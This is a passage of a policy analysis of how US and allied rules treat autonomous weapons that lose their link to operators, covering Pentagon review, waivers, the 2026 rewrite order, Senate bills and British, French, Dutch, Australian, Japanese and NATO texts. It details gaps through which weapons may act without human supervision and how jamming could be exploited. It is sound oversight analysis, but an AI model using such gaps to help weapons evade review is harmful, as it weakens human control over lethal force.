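Some operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are exempt from senior review. They defend bases, ships and vehicles, and may select only "materiel" targets (objects such as missiles and aircraft). The exemptions are meant for weapons whose operators can step in, so it is unclear whether a weapon still qualifies when its operator can't reach it.

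This was a minor problem in 2012, when the exemption covered only weapons with people on site. Scharre explains that those people had physical control of the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts networked defences and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre points out that the Pentagon can now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval. Nobody would be aboard to shut it down, so the link may be the only way to stop it.

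Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt only if they are for local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or too large for people to handle. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also broader because it lacks this condition, an omission Scharre finds interesting. A weapon on an uncrewed boat could therefore qualify even if it deals with threats slow enough to leave time to consult an operator over a working link.

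The directive does not state whether a supervised weapon loses its exemption from senior review when the link to its operator fails. The better reading is that a temporary loss of contact does not change its status. The definition depends on how a weapon is designed, and officials decide whether it is exempt before development and fielding, so it would be strange if the weapon became subject to senior review each time it lost contact.

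That reading does not excuse a poor design, because operators are meant to be able to intervene even under jamming. If a developer expects the enemy to jam a weapon's only communication link, the weapon is not supervised in any useful sense and should go to senior review as an ordinary autonomous weapon.

Under the definition, operators need only be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so contact does not have to be unbroken. The acceptable gap depends on how quickly the weapon can do harm. If a gun can attack a new target every ten seconds, a five-second interruption may not matter, but during a ten-minute interruption the gun could attack 60 targets. The gap could perhaps be longer for a gun on a ship far from any air route than for one near a civilian airport.

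Long interruptions also raise the question of whether combatant commanders are meeting their duties to keep weapons within their exempt uses and to use them consistently with their design. If a commander knows that the enemy is jamming every channel and leaves an uncrewed ship's guns on automatic for six hours, nobody is supervising the guns, and there is a good argument that the commander has taken them outside the exemption. But an enemy is likely to jam a ship just before firing missiles at it, and switching off the guns then could lose the ship. The definition of failure refers to "meeting mission objectives", which supports keeping the guns on during the attack but gives much less support for leaving them on for hours afterwards. Scharre's comments on supervised weapons come closest to this problem, but they deal with malfunctions and the absence of people on site, not link loss.

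The requirement to terminate an engagement or seek operator input still applies to an exempt weapon. If the commander has limited the ship's guns to targets within five kilometres, they may fire at an approaching missile within that range while the link is down. But if an aircraft they are tracking turns away and moves beyond that range, they must end the engagement.

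## How the American rules are reviewed, waived and rewritten

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a drone that keeps choosing its own targets after losing contact with its operator normally has to pass senior review twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials conduct each review, and all three must approve the weapon. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

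### What the officials have to verify

For the largest projects, formal development begins at "Milestone B", a decision point in the Pentagon's buying process. For others it begins after the preliminary design review, so a company can build and fly early prototypes without senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon, explicitly including a prototype, available for operational use. A service that sends experimental drones to a war zone is therefore fielding them, even if it calls the deployment a trial.

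The table lists the checks that matter most for link loss.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping** | The design makes the weapon end an engagement it can't finish within its limits, or obtain operator input. | No separate check |
| **Failures, which can include jamming** | The design minimises their probability and consequences. | Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures. |
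| **Tests** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action. | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. |
| **Operator controls** | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. | Operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. |
| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a full review. |

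The requirement to stop or obtain operator input is only in the first list. Officials must check that the drone's design will make it stop at minute 60, but the second list doesn't specifically require them to confirm that the finished drone does so. The directive's general policy partly fills this gap by requiring testing to give "sufficient confidence" that every weapon will stop when it should, but the officials who approve fielding would have to look for that result themselves.

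Neither list mentions communications, so an official who wants to know what a drone does when jammed has to raise it as a question about failures or enemy action. A working group supports the reviewers, and its member from the Joint Staff directorate responsible for command, control and communications is probably the most likely to ask about this. The group can also advise a service on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the service asks.

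### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Testing requirements also cover the semi-autonomous and defensive weapons that are exempt from senior review. The tests must show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A flight with a clean radio signal wouldn't show this for a drone meant to fight under jamming. A flight against a jammer that always behaves the same way wouldn't show it either, if the real enemy would change frequencies or fake the operator's signal.

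The directive doesn't specify how many flights are enough or how often a drone may attack the wrong thing. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Those thresholds could matter more for jammed drones than anything in the directive, because they would quantify the "acceptable levels" of risk in its definition of failure.

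Software updates can change what a drone does after it loses its link, and the directive requires testers to identify any new "operating states" after an update. A "state transition matrix" describes how the weapon can move from one state to another. If a drone used to go from "link lost" to "returning home", an update that let it go from "link lost" to "attacking" would change the matrix. The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic weapons testing for the Pentagon, could then require new tests of the whole system.

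That director approves test plans only for major projects and others that the Pentagon has placed under the office's oversight. The services must still test the rest, which probably include many cheap loitering munitions, but they are judging weapons they want to buy. The director's office may also have less capacity in future, because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

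### When jamming gets worse

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs another two-stage senior review if the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those the officials considered. Changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment can also require a new review.

The provision on countermeasures makes good sense for link loss. Suppose officials approve a drone on the assumption that jamming will interrupt its link for a minute or two, so it would make few attacks that its operators could not stop. If the army then orders a version for a front where links are down for most of each flight, nearly all its attacks could be out of contact, even with the same targeting software.

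But the provision refers to modified versions and variants. If the enemy brings in better jammers and the army keeps using the same drone, there is no new version to review. The service must monitor whether changes in the operating environment call for more testing, but more testing doesn't necessarily lead to another review by the three officials. The officials could close this gap by approving the drone only for a stated level of jamming, since commanders must use weapons consistently with their approval. The directive doesn't require them to set such a limit, and it doesn't define "substantially".

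### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. A field commander who wants a waiver has to persuade one of them to request it.

The waiver covers only the directive's review provisions. A drone that enters service under a waiver must still meet the requirement to stop or obtain operator input. The testing rules also still apply, as does the services' separate duty to have lawyers review the weapon. But senior officials no longer have to verify that the drone's design meets the requirement to stop. If the army wants the drone from Case B quickly, it could deploy it without anyone outside the army checking what happens at minute 60.

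The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. It also does not require the officials to review the weapon later or tell Congress that they waived the review. Some flexibility is reasonable, because an enemy can introduce a new jammer much faster than the Pentagon can finish two reviews. An expiry date would have kept that flexibility while preventing an emergency waiver from becoming permanent.

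### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The Pentagon has not published a list of weapons it has approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. It was unusually clear in 2019, when it said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. In January 2023, officials told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Later that year, DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials seemed to have a de facto rule against discussing which weapons had been or would be reviewed. In June 2026, the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

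The directive lets the three officials approve an offensive fully autonomous weapon without having to announce it. Just Security therefore goes too far in saying that the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon. It does acknowledge that the Pentagon has never directly said it isn't deploying these weapons, and it mentions that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce them.

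Militaries have good reason to keep a weapon's response to jamming secret, because an enemy who knows that a drone flies home after three minutes without a signal can defeat it by jamming it for that long. It is less clear what an enemy would gain from learning how many waivers the deputy secretary had granted. Without even that figure, outsiders can't tell whether senior review has ever changed how a weapon behaves when it loses contact with its operator.

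The Pentagon's general statements can also mislead. In June 2026 an official told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require this. The official may only have meant that a person decides to launch the weapon, but the statement resembles a Pentagon colonel's 2021 claim, which CSIS called wrong.

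### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an updated directive. The memorandum followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

The revised directive was due by 3 September, but none appears to have become public by early December 2026, so any changes to the wording on communications, termination or operator input cannot yet be assessed. The 2023 text is presumably still in force, though the Pentagon could have finished a new version without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new rules may never be public.

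The memorandum does not mention link loss, but the new directive must be consistent with its general policy on AI. Parts of that policy favour weapons that keep working when jammed. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for robust AI, defined as able to maintain performance outside intended operating conditions. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. An enemy with a jammer can prevent use of a drone that holds its fire whenever it loses contact, so a drafter could cite that sentence as a reason to let the drone continue its mission. But the sentence recommends contract clauses as a remedy, which suggests it was aimed mainly at suppliers that might switch off their software.

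Another part of the policy supports stricter rules. AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An operator can do neither over a dead link. Taken literally, this requirement would restrict AI weapons out of contact more than the 2023 directive does. The drafters could argue that no correction is needed while a weapon stays within its mission limits. The memorandum therefore allows them to tighten or loosen the rules on link loss.

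The directive must also be reviewed every year. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. But a weapon can take several years to develop. A drone might pass its first senior review under one version of the directive and reach its second under another, and the memorandum has no rule for that situation.

### Arguments over what to change

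Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the secretary of defense a week after the memorandum to warn against a hasty rewrite. He credits the existing directive with ensuring that weapons have geographical limits, allow termination and can withstand enemy manipulation. He argues that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in the countries that host them, and that an enemy might provoke such an accident so that the host country expels American forces. For example, an enemy that knows a drone starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact could wait until the drone is near allied vehicles and then jam it.

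Horowitz told NOTUS that the rewrite was less of a concern because the military would want reliable weapons anyway. That is a fair point about weapons that crash or hit the wrong vehicle, but it is less reassuring about a drone that reliably attacks what its software selects after the operator can no longer cancel the attack. The 2023 revision also gives some support to Gallego's worry about speed, because it dropped the lost-communications clause and leading commentators didn't notice.

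Just Security argues for clarifying the directive's definitions rather than overhauling it. It mainly proposes specifying how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. If the new text made clear that a tank formation stops being a group once its tanks scatter, a jammed semi-autonomous drone would then have to break off its attack. Just Security also calls on the Pentagon to explain how its categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. It does not propose a separate rule for lost communications.

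CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change. It would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. Officials would then have to consider two links, one between the operator and the software and another between the software and the drone. If the first failed, the software could keep sending targets to a drone whose own link still worked, and officials who reviewed only the drone would miss the problem. The proposal therefore suits networks of drones better, but it would also bring far more software into weapons reviews and probably slow them down.

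### The Senate's provisions

Congress could limit the rewrite by law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for its version of the annual defence bill, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. According to Liang, the bill would write the senior review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it with a new directive. It would also require autonomous weapons to allow operator supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control.

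A separate Senate bill before Congress, S. 4682, has similar provisions and shows how they might apply to link loss. It calls for fail-safe mechanisms that "enable manual control when autonomous systems are degraded, jammed, spoofed". This would be difficult for a distant drone, which would need a backup channel. If the enemy jammed that channel too, the quoted words don't specify whether the drone should stop or continue.

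S. 4682 also has qualifications that would exempt many weapons from its strictest reading. It applies these requirements "to the maximum extent practicable", and it requires supervision and ways to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". The developer of a missile with no data link could argue that intervention is not appropriate to that design.

The committee's bill would also require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would have to report incidents to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. Under these provisions, lawmakers at least could learn much more about link loss than the Pentagon now reveals. Records from small munitions would be hard to recover, however, because a jammed loitering munition can't transmit them and usually destroys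 any copy on board when it hits the target.

Other senators introduced their own bills. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons. Liang writes that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the details to the department.

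A motion to end debate on whether to take up the Senate bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate recorded another motion to proceed on 27 July. The bill had probably not become law by the end of November, because a Pentagon memo of 30 November still treated legislation on a new drone command, which the bill would permit, as pending. The committee's provisions on autonomous weapons are therefore best treated as proposals.

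### A new command for autonomous weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent's later article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and according to the memo, the secretary can delegate available powers if Congress does not act.

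Those powers matter because the 2023 directive gives different duties to those who develop weapons and those who use them. The services design and test weapons, train operators and submit autonomous weapons for senior review. Combatant commanders must use weapons only in approved or exempt ways. The new command might both develop and use weapons. If its drones kept losing contact in combat, the same commander could be responsible for changing their software, testing the change and deciding whether to keep using them.

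US Special Operations Command is a precedent for combining the roles, since the directive already lists it alongside the services as a developer of weapons. Combining them could also help, because a commander who sees drones failing under jamming can order a fix without waiting for another part of the Pentagon. But the Senate bill may go further by making the head of the proposed drone command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to PRIA's automated summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

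The announced plans do not change who approves autonomous weapons. Unless a new directive or law provides otherwise, the command would still have to submit its non-exempt weapons to the three officials who review them at each stage, or get one of the four reviewing officials to request a waiver.

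## What allied governments require when contact is lost

American allies have written far more about human control than about lost communications, so what they expect of a jammed weapon depends largely on how they define control. If control means a person supervising the weapon over a working link, jamming ends it. If it means limits that a commander sets before launch, those limits remain in the weapon's software after the link is lost. Some governments also count design, testing and training as control, so a lost link removes only part of it.

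### Britain's lost-link procedure for armed drones

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual for commanders and planners, stated that all armed remotely piloted aircraft "have an assured lost-link procedure". An aircraft that lost its link might circle or climb to regain the signal, return to base, or fly to a safe area where its crew could recover it. The manual advised staff officers to tell the media that a drone without a link is not completely uncontrolled, because it flies using its own sensors.

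This procedure governs where the aircraft goes. The passage doesn't define "assured" or mention weapons, so a drone could follow the procedure whether or not its software allowed it to fire. That mattered little in 2017, when Britain's only armed drone was the Reaper, whose crew made the critical decisions, but it would be a serious gap for the drone in Case B, which can find and attack vehicles by itself.

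The manual's planning rules are also mostly about flight safety. Planners had to prepare separately for losing the control link, the sensor link and satellite navigation. The drone's pre-programmed route home had to avoid other aircraft, and any diversion airfield might have to handle an armed drone. If there was no suitable airfield, planners were to consider landing areas held by friendly forces, to recover sensitive equipment.

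One legal passage in the manual deals more directly with the use of force, stating that a drone's communications link "may provide a legally acceptable fail-safe mechanism", which military lawyers will consider when they review the weapon. So the ability to call off an attack may be part of the reason a drone is lawful. A reviewer could then insist that the drone hold fire without a link, but the manual leaves this to the review of each weapon. Reviewers also need to know what data the crew sees and how long the system takes to respond to a command, both of which a degraded link makes worse.

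The British manual's definition of an unmanned aircraft left out the weapons most likely to continue an attack. It excluded any system whose main purpose was to deliver a warhead and that was not designed to be recovered. That would rule out most loitering munitions, so the assurance about armed aircraft would not cover them. The American lost-communications clause of 2012 used a broader definition, which could include them.

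The manual also promised that the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control". This did not seem to require a live link, because the same paragraph accepted defensive systems with automatic modes on the basis that a person always sets the parameters. The manual gave the example of a future drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. If jammed, such a drone couldn't report or receive an authorisation, so it would have to hold fire. But the manual used this example to illustrate what more automation might allow and did not make it a rule.

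The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the manual and replaced it with *UK Air Power* (2022). The 2017 text therefore shows how British officials approached the problem, but it no longer applies.

### NATO's airworthiness standard

NATO's airworthiness standard for military drones, STANAG 4671, requires manufacturers to establish a strategy for losing the command link and set it out in the flight manual. The system must also alert the crew when the link fails. The standard covers fixed-wing drones of between 150 kg and 20 tonnes that regularly share airspace with other aircraft, so it excludes most small loitering munitions.

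The first edition of the airworthiness standard, issued in 2009, expressly excluded the carriage and release of weapons and the security of the data link against deliberate interference. These limits make sense in a document meant to stop drones from colliding with airliners or falling on houses, but they mean that a drone can be certified as airworthy without anyone having decided whether it may attack while jammed.

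The two kinds of rule can also conflict. Suppose the drone in Case A has a flight program that sends it home one minute after it loses contact, and a weapon program that keeps it tracking the vehicle its operator selected. Somebody has to decide which program takes priority, and an airworthiness standard that excludes weapons doesn't cover that decision.

A European Defence Agency case study presents a scenario in which an experienced drone operator is helping her battalion defend a strategic position when she suddenly loses the signal and control of her drone. It is only the third time she has used a drone with AI-based tracking and engagement in the field. The agency uses the scenario to examine how AI affects people and organisations, and does not set a rule for what the drone should do.

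### Britain's acceptance of limits set before launch

Britain has stated that human control does not always need a live link. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision, "or control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

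The policy contains nothing on lost communications. Under its second option, the drone in Case B could remain under human control after minute 20, because the commander has already set its area, duration and target type. But the policy doesn't require that result, because it leaves the form of control to be decided case by case. A British commander could insist on live supervision for a drone over a town and accept preset limits for one over open sea.

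The ministry's main argument for preset limits is speed. To defend a ship against hypersonic missiles, it may need a system that opens fire faster than a person can react, and requiring live supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint". This is convincing for a ship's gun, whose crew is nearby and whose targets are incoming missiles, but less so for a drone that spends 40 minutes out of contact looking for trucks. In the drone's case, distance or jamming prevents supervision, and a person would have had plenty of time to decide.

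The policy's ethical principle on responsibility could still restrict such a drone. Officials must explain the means of human control and "the nature and limitations of that control", and the person responsible for the system must be satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. For the Case B drone, officials would have to explain that nobody can cancel an attack once the enemy jams the link. The person responsible might refuse to accept this limitation, but the policy doesn't require them to refuse.

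Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. How much this pledge covers depends on the definition of "autonomous". The 2017 manual reserved the term for a system capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the House of Lords, Enemark argues that this seems to cover only systems run by some highly sophisticated future AI, while broader definitions include existing weapons. The Case B drone, which matches camera images against a list of vehicles, would be autonomous under the American definition but probably not under the manual's.

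### What JSP 936 adds

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the 2022 policy into instructions for the ministry's staff. It defines an autonomous system slightly more broadly, as one "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting". A drone told to destroy the military vehicles in a square might meet this definition without understanding anyone's intent. But the definition applies only within JSP 936, so it doesn't necessarily widen the older pledge.

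JSP 936 has no clause on lost communications, but it requires measures that "constrain or bound the system's behaviours", and suggests that these may be geographical, time-based or functional. These measures resemble the mission limits in the US directive, but JSP 936 lacks that directive's specific requirement to stop or obtain operator input. A British developer would have to build that response into the limits.

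JSP 936 requires designers to define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. If the domain includes jamming, the ministry must test the drone under jamming, and the drone may be designed to continue its mission. If it does not, a jammed drone is arguably operating outside its domain, where the ministry must have demonstrated "safe behaviours". A developer can therefore choose which requirement applies by deciding how much jamming to plan for. Planning for more is good engineering, but it also makes it easier to justify a drone that keeps attacking.

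JSP 936 comes closest to addressing lost contact in its rules on assurance. Where the AI may leave its design domain, including because of enemy action, staff must carefully consider how it should fail. JSP 936 gives "fail safe" and "fail operational" as examples but does not require either. For an armed drone, failing safe might mean holding fire and flying home, while failing operational might mean continuing the mission.

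Other provisions help before or after a flight more than during it. If an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, the ministry must halt its deployment "in a safe manner". If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until the right officials have reviewed it. Commanders could ground the rest of a fleet under this rule, but they couldn't use it to stop a drone that no longer receives signals. When the "contexts of use" change, staff must re-examine how people control the system. A move to a front with much heavier jamming should count as such a change, but a loss of signal in mid-flight probably would not, because nobody could re-examine the controls in time.

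Britain may require senior officials to approve a weapon like the Case B drone, but its review is based on risk, whereas the Pentagon starts from whether a weapon is autonomous. The Ministry of Defence gives each use of AI a risk rating and sends "critical" or "severe" cases to its second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Staff base the rating on the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. If they trust the drone's mission limits, they could rate it lower and send it to less senior officials, even though it will often operate out of contact.

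In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" a recommended one. But its cover note describes the document as "in many ways" an "ideal end state", and projects that can't comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. JSP 936 also applies to foreign technology, so before British forces use an American weapon's AI, a responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if the Pentagon has approved it.

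In a 2025 report, the UK Ministry of Defence still described JSP 936 as its main policy framework for military AI. The directive is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*, so officials may have more detailed guidance on link loss than the public has.

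### France's fixed frame

French advisers have described more fully than Britain what a weapon may not do without its commanders. *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), an opinion by the defence ministry's ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), distinguishes two categories of weapon. A SALA, or fully autonomous lethal weapon, can change its own operating rules and exceed the limits its commanders set. A SALIA, or partially autonomous lethal weapon, can identify and attack targets by itself, but only within a limited time and area and under conditions its commanders have chosen. The committee would ban French forces from using SALA and allow SALIA with safeguards.

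The word "partially" can mislead, because a SALIA may do everything the Case B drone does. The drone has a fixed square, hour and type of target, so it can keep attacking after minute 20 without leaving its frame. A 2020 report by two French members of parliament would probably have classified it differently, because it defined a SALA as a weapon able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Under that definition, the drone could be a SALA from launch.

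The committee's recommendations are much stricter once a mission changes. Only the chain of command may alter a mission's objectives or cancel it. If a SALIA needs a new frame, it must alert the chain of command and get explicit approval, however urgent the situation. In Case C, the drone would have to stop at minute 60 because it can't alert anyone or receive that approval. The 2023 American directive leads to the same result, but would let an operator extend the mission over a working link, a decision France's committee would reserve for the chain of command.

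A sensible reading of the rule on cancellation lets commanders order a drone in advance to abort its mission if it loses contact. Read literally, the rule could seem to forbid this, but a drone that commanders have programmed to fly home after three minutes without contact does not overrule them by doing so.

The opinion also bars one SALIA from giving another a mission that exceeds its original frame without the command's approval. If jamming cuts off one drone but not its neighbour, the neighbour could perhaps relay an order that commanders have approved, but it could not send the isolated drone into the next valley without their approval.

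Reporting back is harder to reconcile with link loss. The definition of a SALIA requires safeguards against commanders giving up two essential tasks, assessing the situation and reporting ("compte rendu" in the French text). A jammed drone can't send reports, but on the better reading it can still qualify as a SALIA, because the definition is concerned with commanders abandoning these tasks, and an enemy who jams the link has not made them do so. A strict reader could argue that a weapon meant to fight for long periods without a link does not qualify, and that argument is stronger if commanders send the drone out expecting to hear nothing from it.

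The committee recommends mechanisms to guarantee human control, including emergency deactivation "where appropriate" ("si c'est opportun"). It doesn't require an off switch on every weapon or specify whether the mechanism must work without a link.

The committee accepted that exceeding the set limits might occasionally bring a military advantage, and that a commander might then find it acceptable. It therefore wanted technical or organisational guarantees as well as good behaviour by users. This is firmer than the American exemption from senior review, which depends partly on how a developer intends a weapon to function.

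The opinion excludes remotely operated drones because a crew controls them through a communications link. But a drone that is remotely operated for most of its flight, and starts to select targets only when jammed, is arguably a SALIA from the start because it has that function. If the ministry classified it by its normal use instead, the committee's safeguards would not apply once the drone was jammed and selecting targets, when they would be most needed.

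The committee's opinion is not binding by itself. ActuIA's *Intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* reported that the ministry called it independent and promised to study it. The ministry also condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, which it defined much as the committee did. The École de guerre économique's later *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif* describes France as still rejecting SALA and allowing SALIA under strict conditions. The Comité d'éthique de la défense has since issued a broader opinion on military AI, with nine principles and 12 recommendations.

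*Amendement n° DN549* (Chatelain and Bayou, 2023), which was withdrawn, proposed a simpler rule for France. It would have added a sentence to the military planning law for 2024 to 2030 stating that new drone capabilities have a level of autonomy at which human supervision is "toujours présente" (always present). Taken literally, this would have left little room for a drone that attacks while out of contact, though the government could have replied that preset limits are a form of supervision.

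### The Dutch definition

The Netherlands included the inability to stop an attack in its definition of an autonomous weapon. Two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs and the other on international law, proposed the definition in a joint 2015 report. It covers weapons that select and engage targets matching predefined criteria without human intervention, after a person has decided to deploy them knowing that nobody can stop the attack once launched. The government accepted the definition in its 2016 response.

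Under the Dutch approach, losing the link changes little for a weapon that meets the definition, because its commander never counted on being able to recall it. Human control has to come earlier, when people choose the targets, the weapon and the time and place of the attack. The advisers called this the "wider loop". Relying on these earlier decisions puts a heavy burden on planning. If the commander of the Case B drone can't rule out families driving through the square in the next hour, there is no later chance to correct a mistake.

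The definition fits less well when a commander expects to keep contact and then loses it. The Case B drone had a working link at launch, so its commander did not deploy it on the understanding that the attack could not be stopped. The drone could therefore fall outside the definition, even though from minute 20 it behaved exactly like a weapon that meets it. A careful planner would treat any drone likely to face jamming as one that nobody can recall.

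The same bodies published another report on the subject in 2021, covering regulation and investment. By 2022 the Dutch government supported an international ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control, together with rules for less autonomous ones.

### Control across a weapon's whole life in Australia and Japan

In a 2019 paper for the GGE on its "system of control", Australia described control as a series of layers that runs from law and policy through design, testing, training, planning and the attack itself to the evaluation afterwards. Legal reviews are an important part of this system. Devitt and Copeland (2021) write in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* that the country commits to reviewing all new weapons to ensure that forces operate them "within acceptable systems of control".

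This approach helps with link loss because several groups of people can address the problem before it happens. Engineers can choose what the drone does when the signal stops, testers can jam it, and planners can keep it away from towns. But the approach makes it hard to tell when control has failed. If the Case B drone attacks a bus at minute 30, officials could point to the layers that worked, even though the operator could have prevented the attack with a working link. Layered control doesn't by itself determine how many layers a weapon can lose before it must stop.

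Australian forces may also have to work with allies who use different standards. An article on the Australian Army's professional website, The Cove, compares three phrases used by coalition partners. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The article quotes Britain as requiring "appropriate human oversight", though JSP 936 itself more often refers to "meaningful human control". A coalition commander could not determine from any of these phrases whether an ally's jammed drone will fly home or attack, so partners would have to exchange that information separately.

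Japan's 2025 guidelines cover research and development of defence equipment that uses AI, so most of their controls apply before a weapon exists. The defence ministry classifies this equipment as higher or lower risk according to the AI's influence on destructive force. Higher-risk projects must pass a review of whether they would comply with international law and keep people appropriately involved, and the ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Later technical checks cover matters such as reliability, safety and operators' understanding of the system. A Japanese reviewer could use these checks to ask what a drone does when jammed, but the general duty to keep people involved does not set a specific rule for link loss, such as whether the drone must stop.

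### What allies have promised together

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under one of them, "governability", AI applications must allow for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. They must also allow for steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 but kept the principles.

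NATO's wording is close to the Pentagon's "Governable" principle, and neither covers a drone programmed to keep attacking when jammed. NATO's version is slightly looser because it lists disengagement and deactivation only as examples of the steps an application must allow. A member could argue that a drone meets the principle if it limits itself to a smaller area when jammed, even if it doesn't switch off.

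The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023 and revised that November, has a similar provision. States that endorse it should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It also calls on people to use appropriate care when they develop, deploy and use military AI. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper written to support Canada's leadership of a working group on accountability under the declaration, suggests that such care requires commanders and operators to make conscious decisions for each situation, informed by the system's function and their own training on it. For link loss, this would mean that before launching a drone, a commander should at least know what it will do without a signal.

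That would be a modest but useful standard, and many of the national texts would support it. But the declaration is not legally binding and creates no body to check whether commanders know the answer. In the CCW talks, allies have offered more specific ideas on recalling or disabling weapons, but only as proposals.

The table sets out the rules and commitments that bear on link loss.

| Country or body | Text | Date | Expected behaviour on link loss | Legal status |
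|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* | 2017 | Armed aircraft follow a lost-link flight procedure, such as circling or returning to base. | Military doctrine, now withdrawn |
| Britain | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | 2022 | None stated. Control may be live or through preset limits. | Government policy |
| Britain | JSP 936, Part 1 | 2024 | None stated. Staff must consider failure behaviour, such as failing safe or continuing. | Internal directive that allows managed exceptions |
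| France | Defence ethics committee's opinion | 2021 | The weapon stays within its frame and needs the command's approval for a new one. | Independent advice |
| Netherlands | Advisory report and government response | 2015–16 | No single behaviour follows from the definition, which covers weapons nobody can stop after launch. | Advice, with a definition the government accepted |
| Australia | "System of control" paper | 2019 | Depends on controls applied from design to the attack. | Description of national practice |
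| Japan | Guidelines on defence equipment using AI | 2025 | Depends on reviews during research and development. | Ministry guidelines |
| NATO | STANAG 4671 | 2009, later revised | The drone follows a flight strategy for a lost command link. The 2009 edition excludes weapon release. | Technical standard that members apply nationally |
| NATO | "Governability" principle | 2021 | No specific response to link loss. Systems must allow steps such as deactivation after unintended behaviour. | Political commitment |
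| States endorsing the US-led declaration | Political Declaration | 2023 | No specific response to link loss. States should have safeguards against failures, such as deactivation. | Not legally binding |

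## State proposals for recalling or disabling a weapon out of contact

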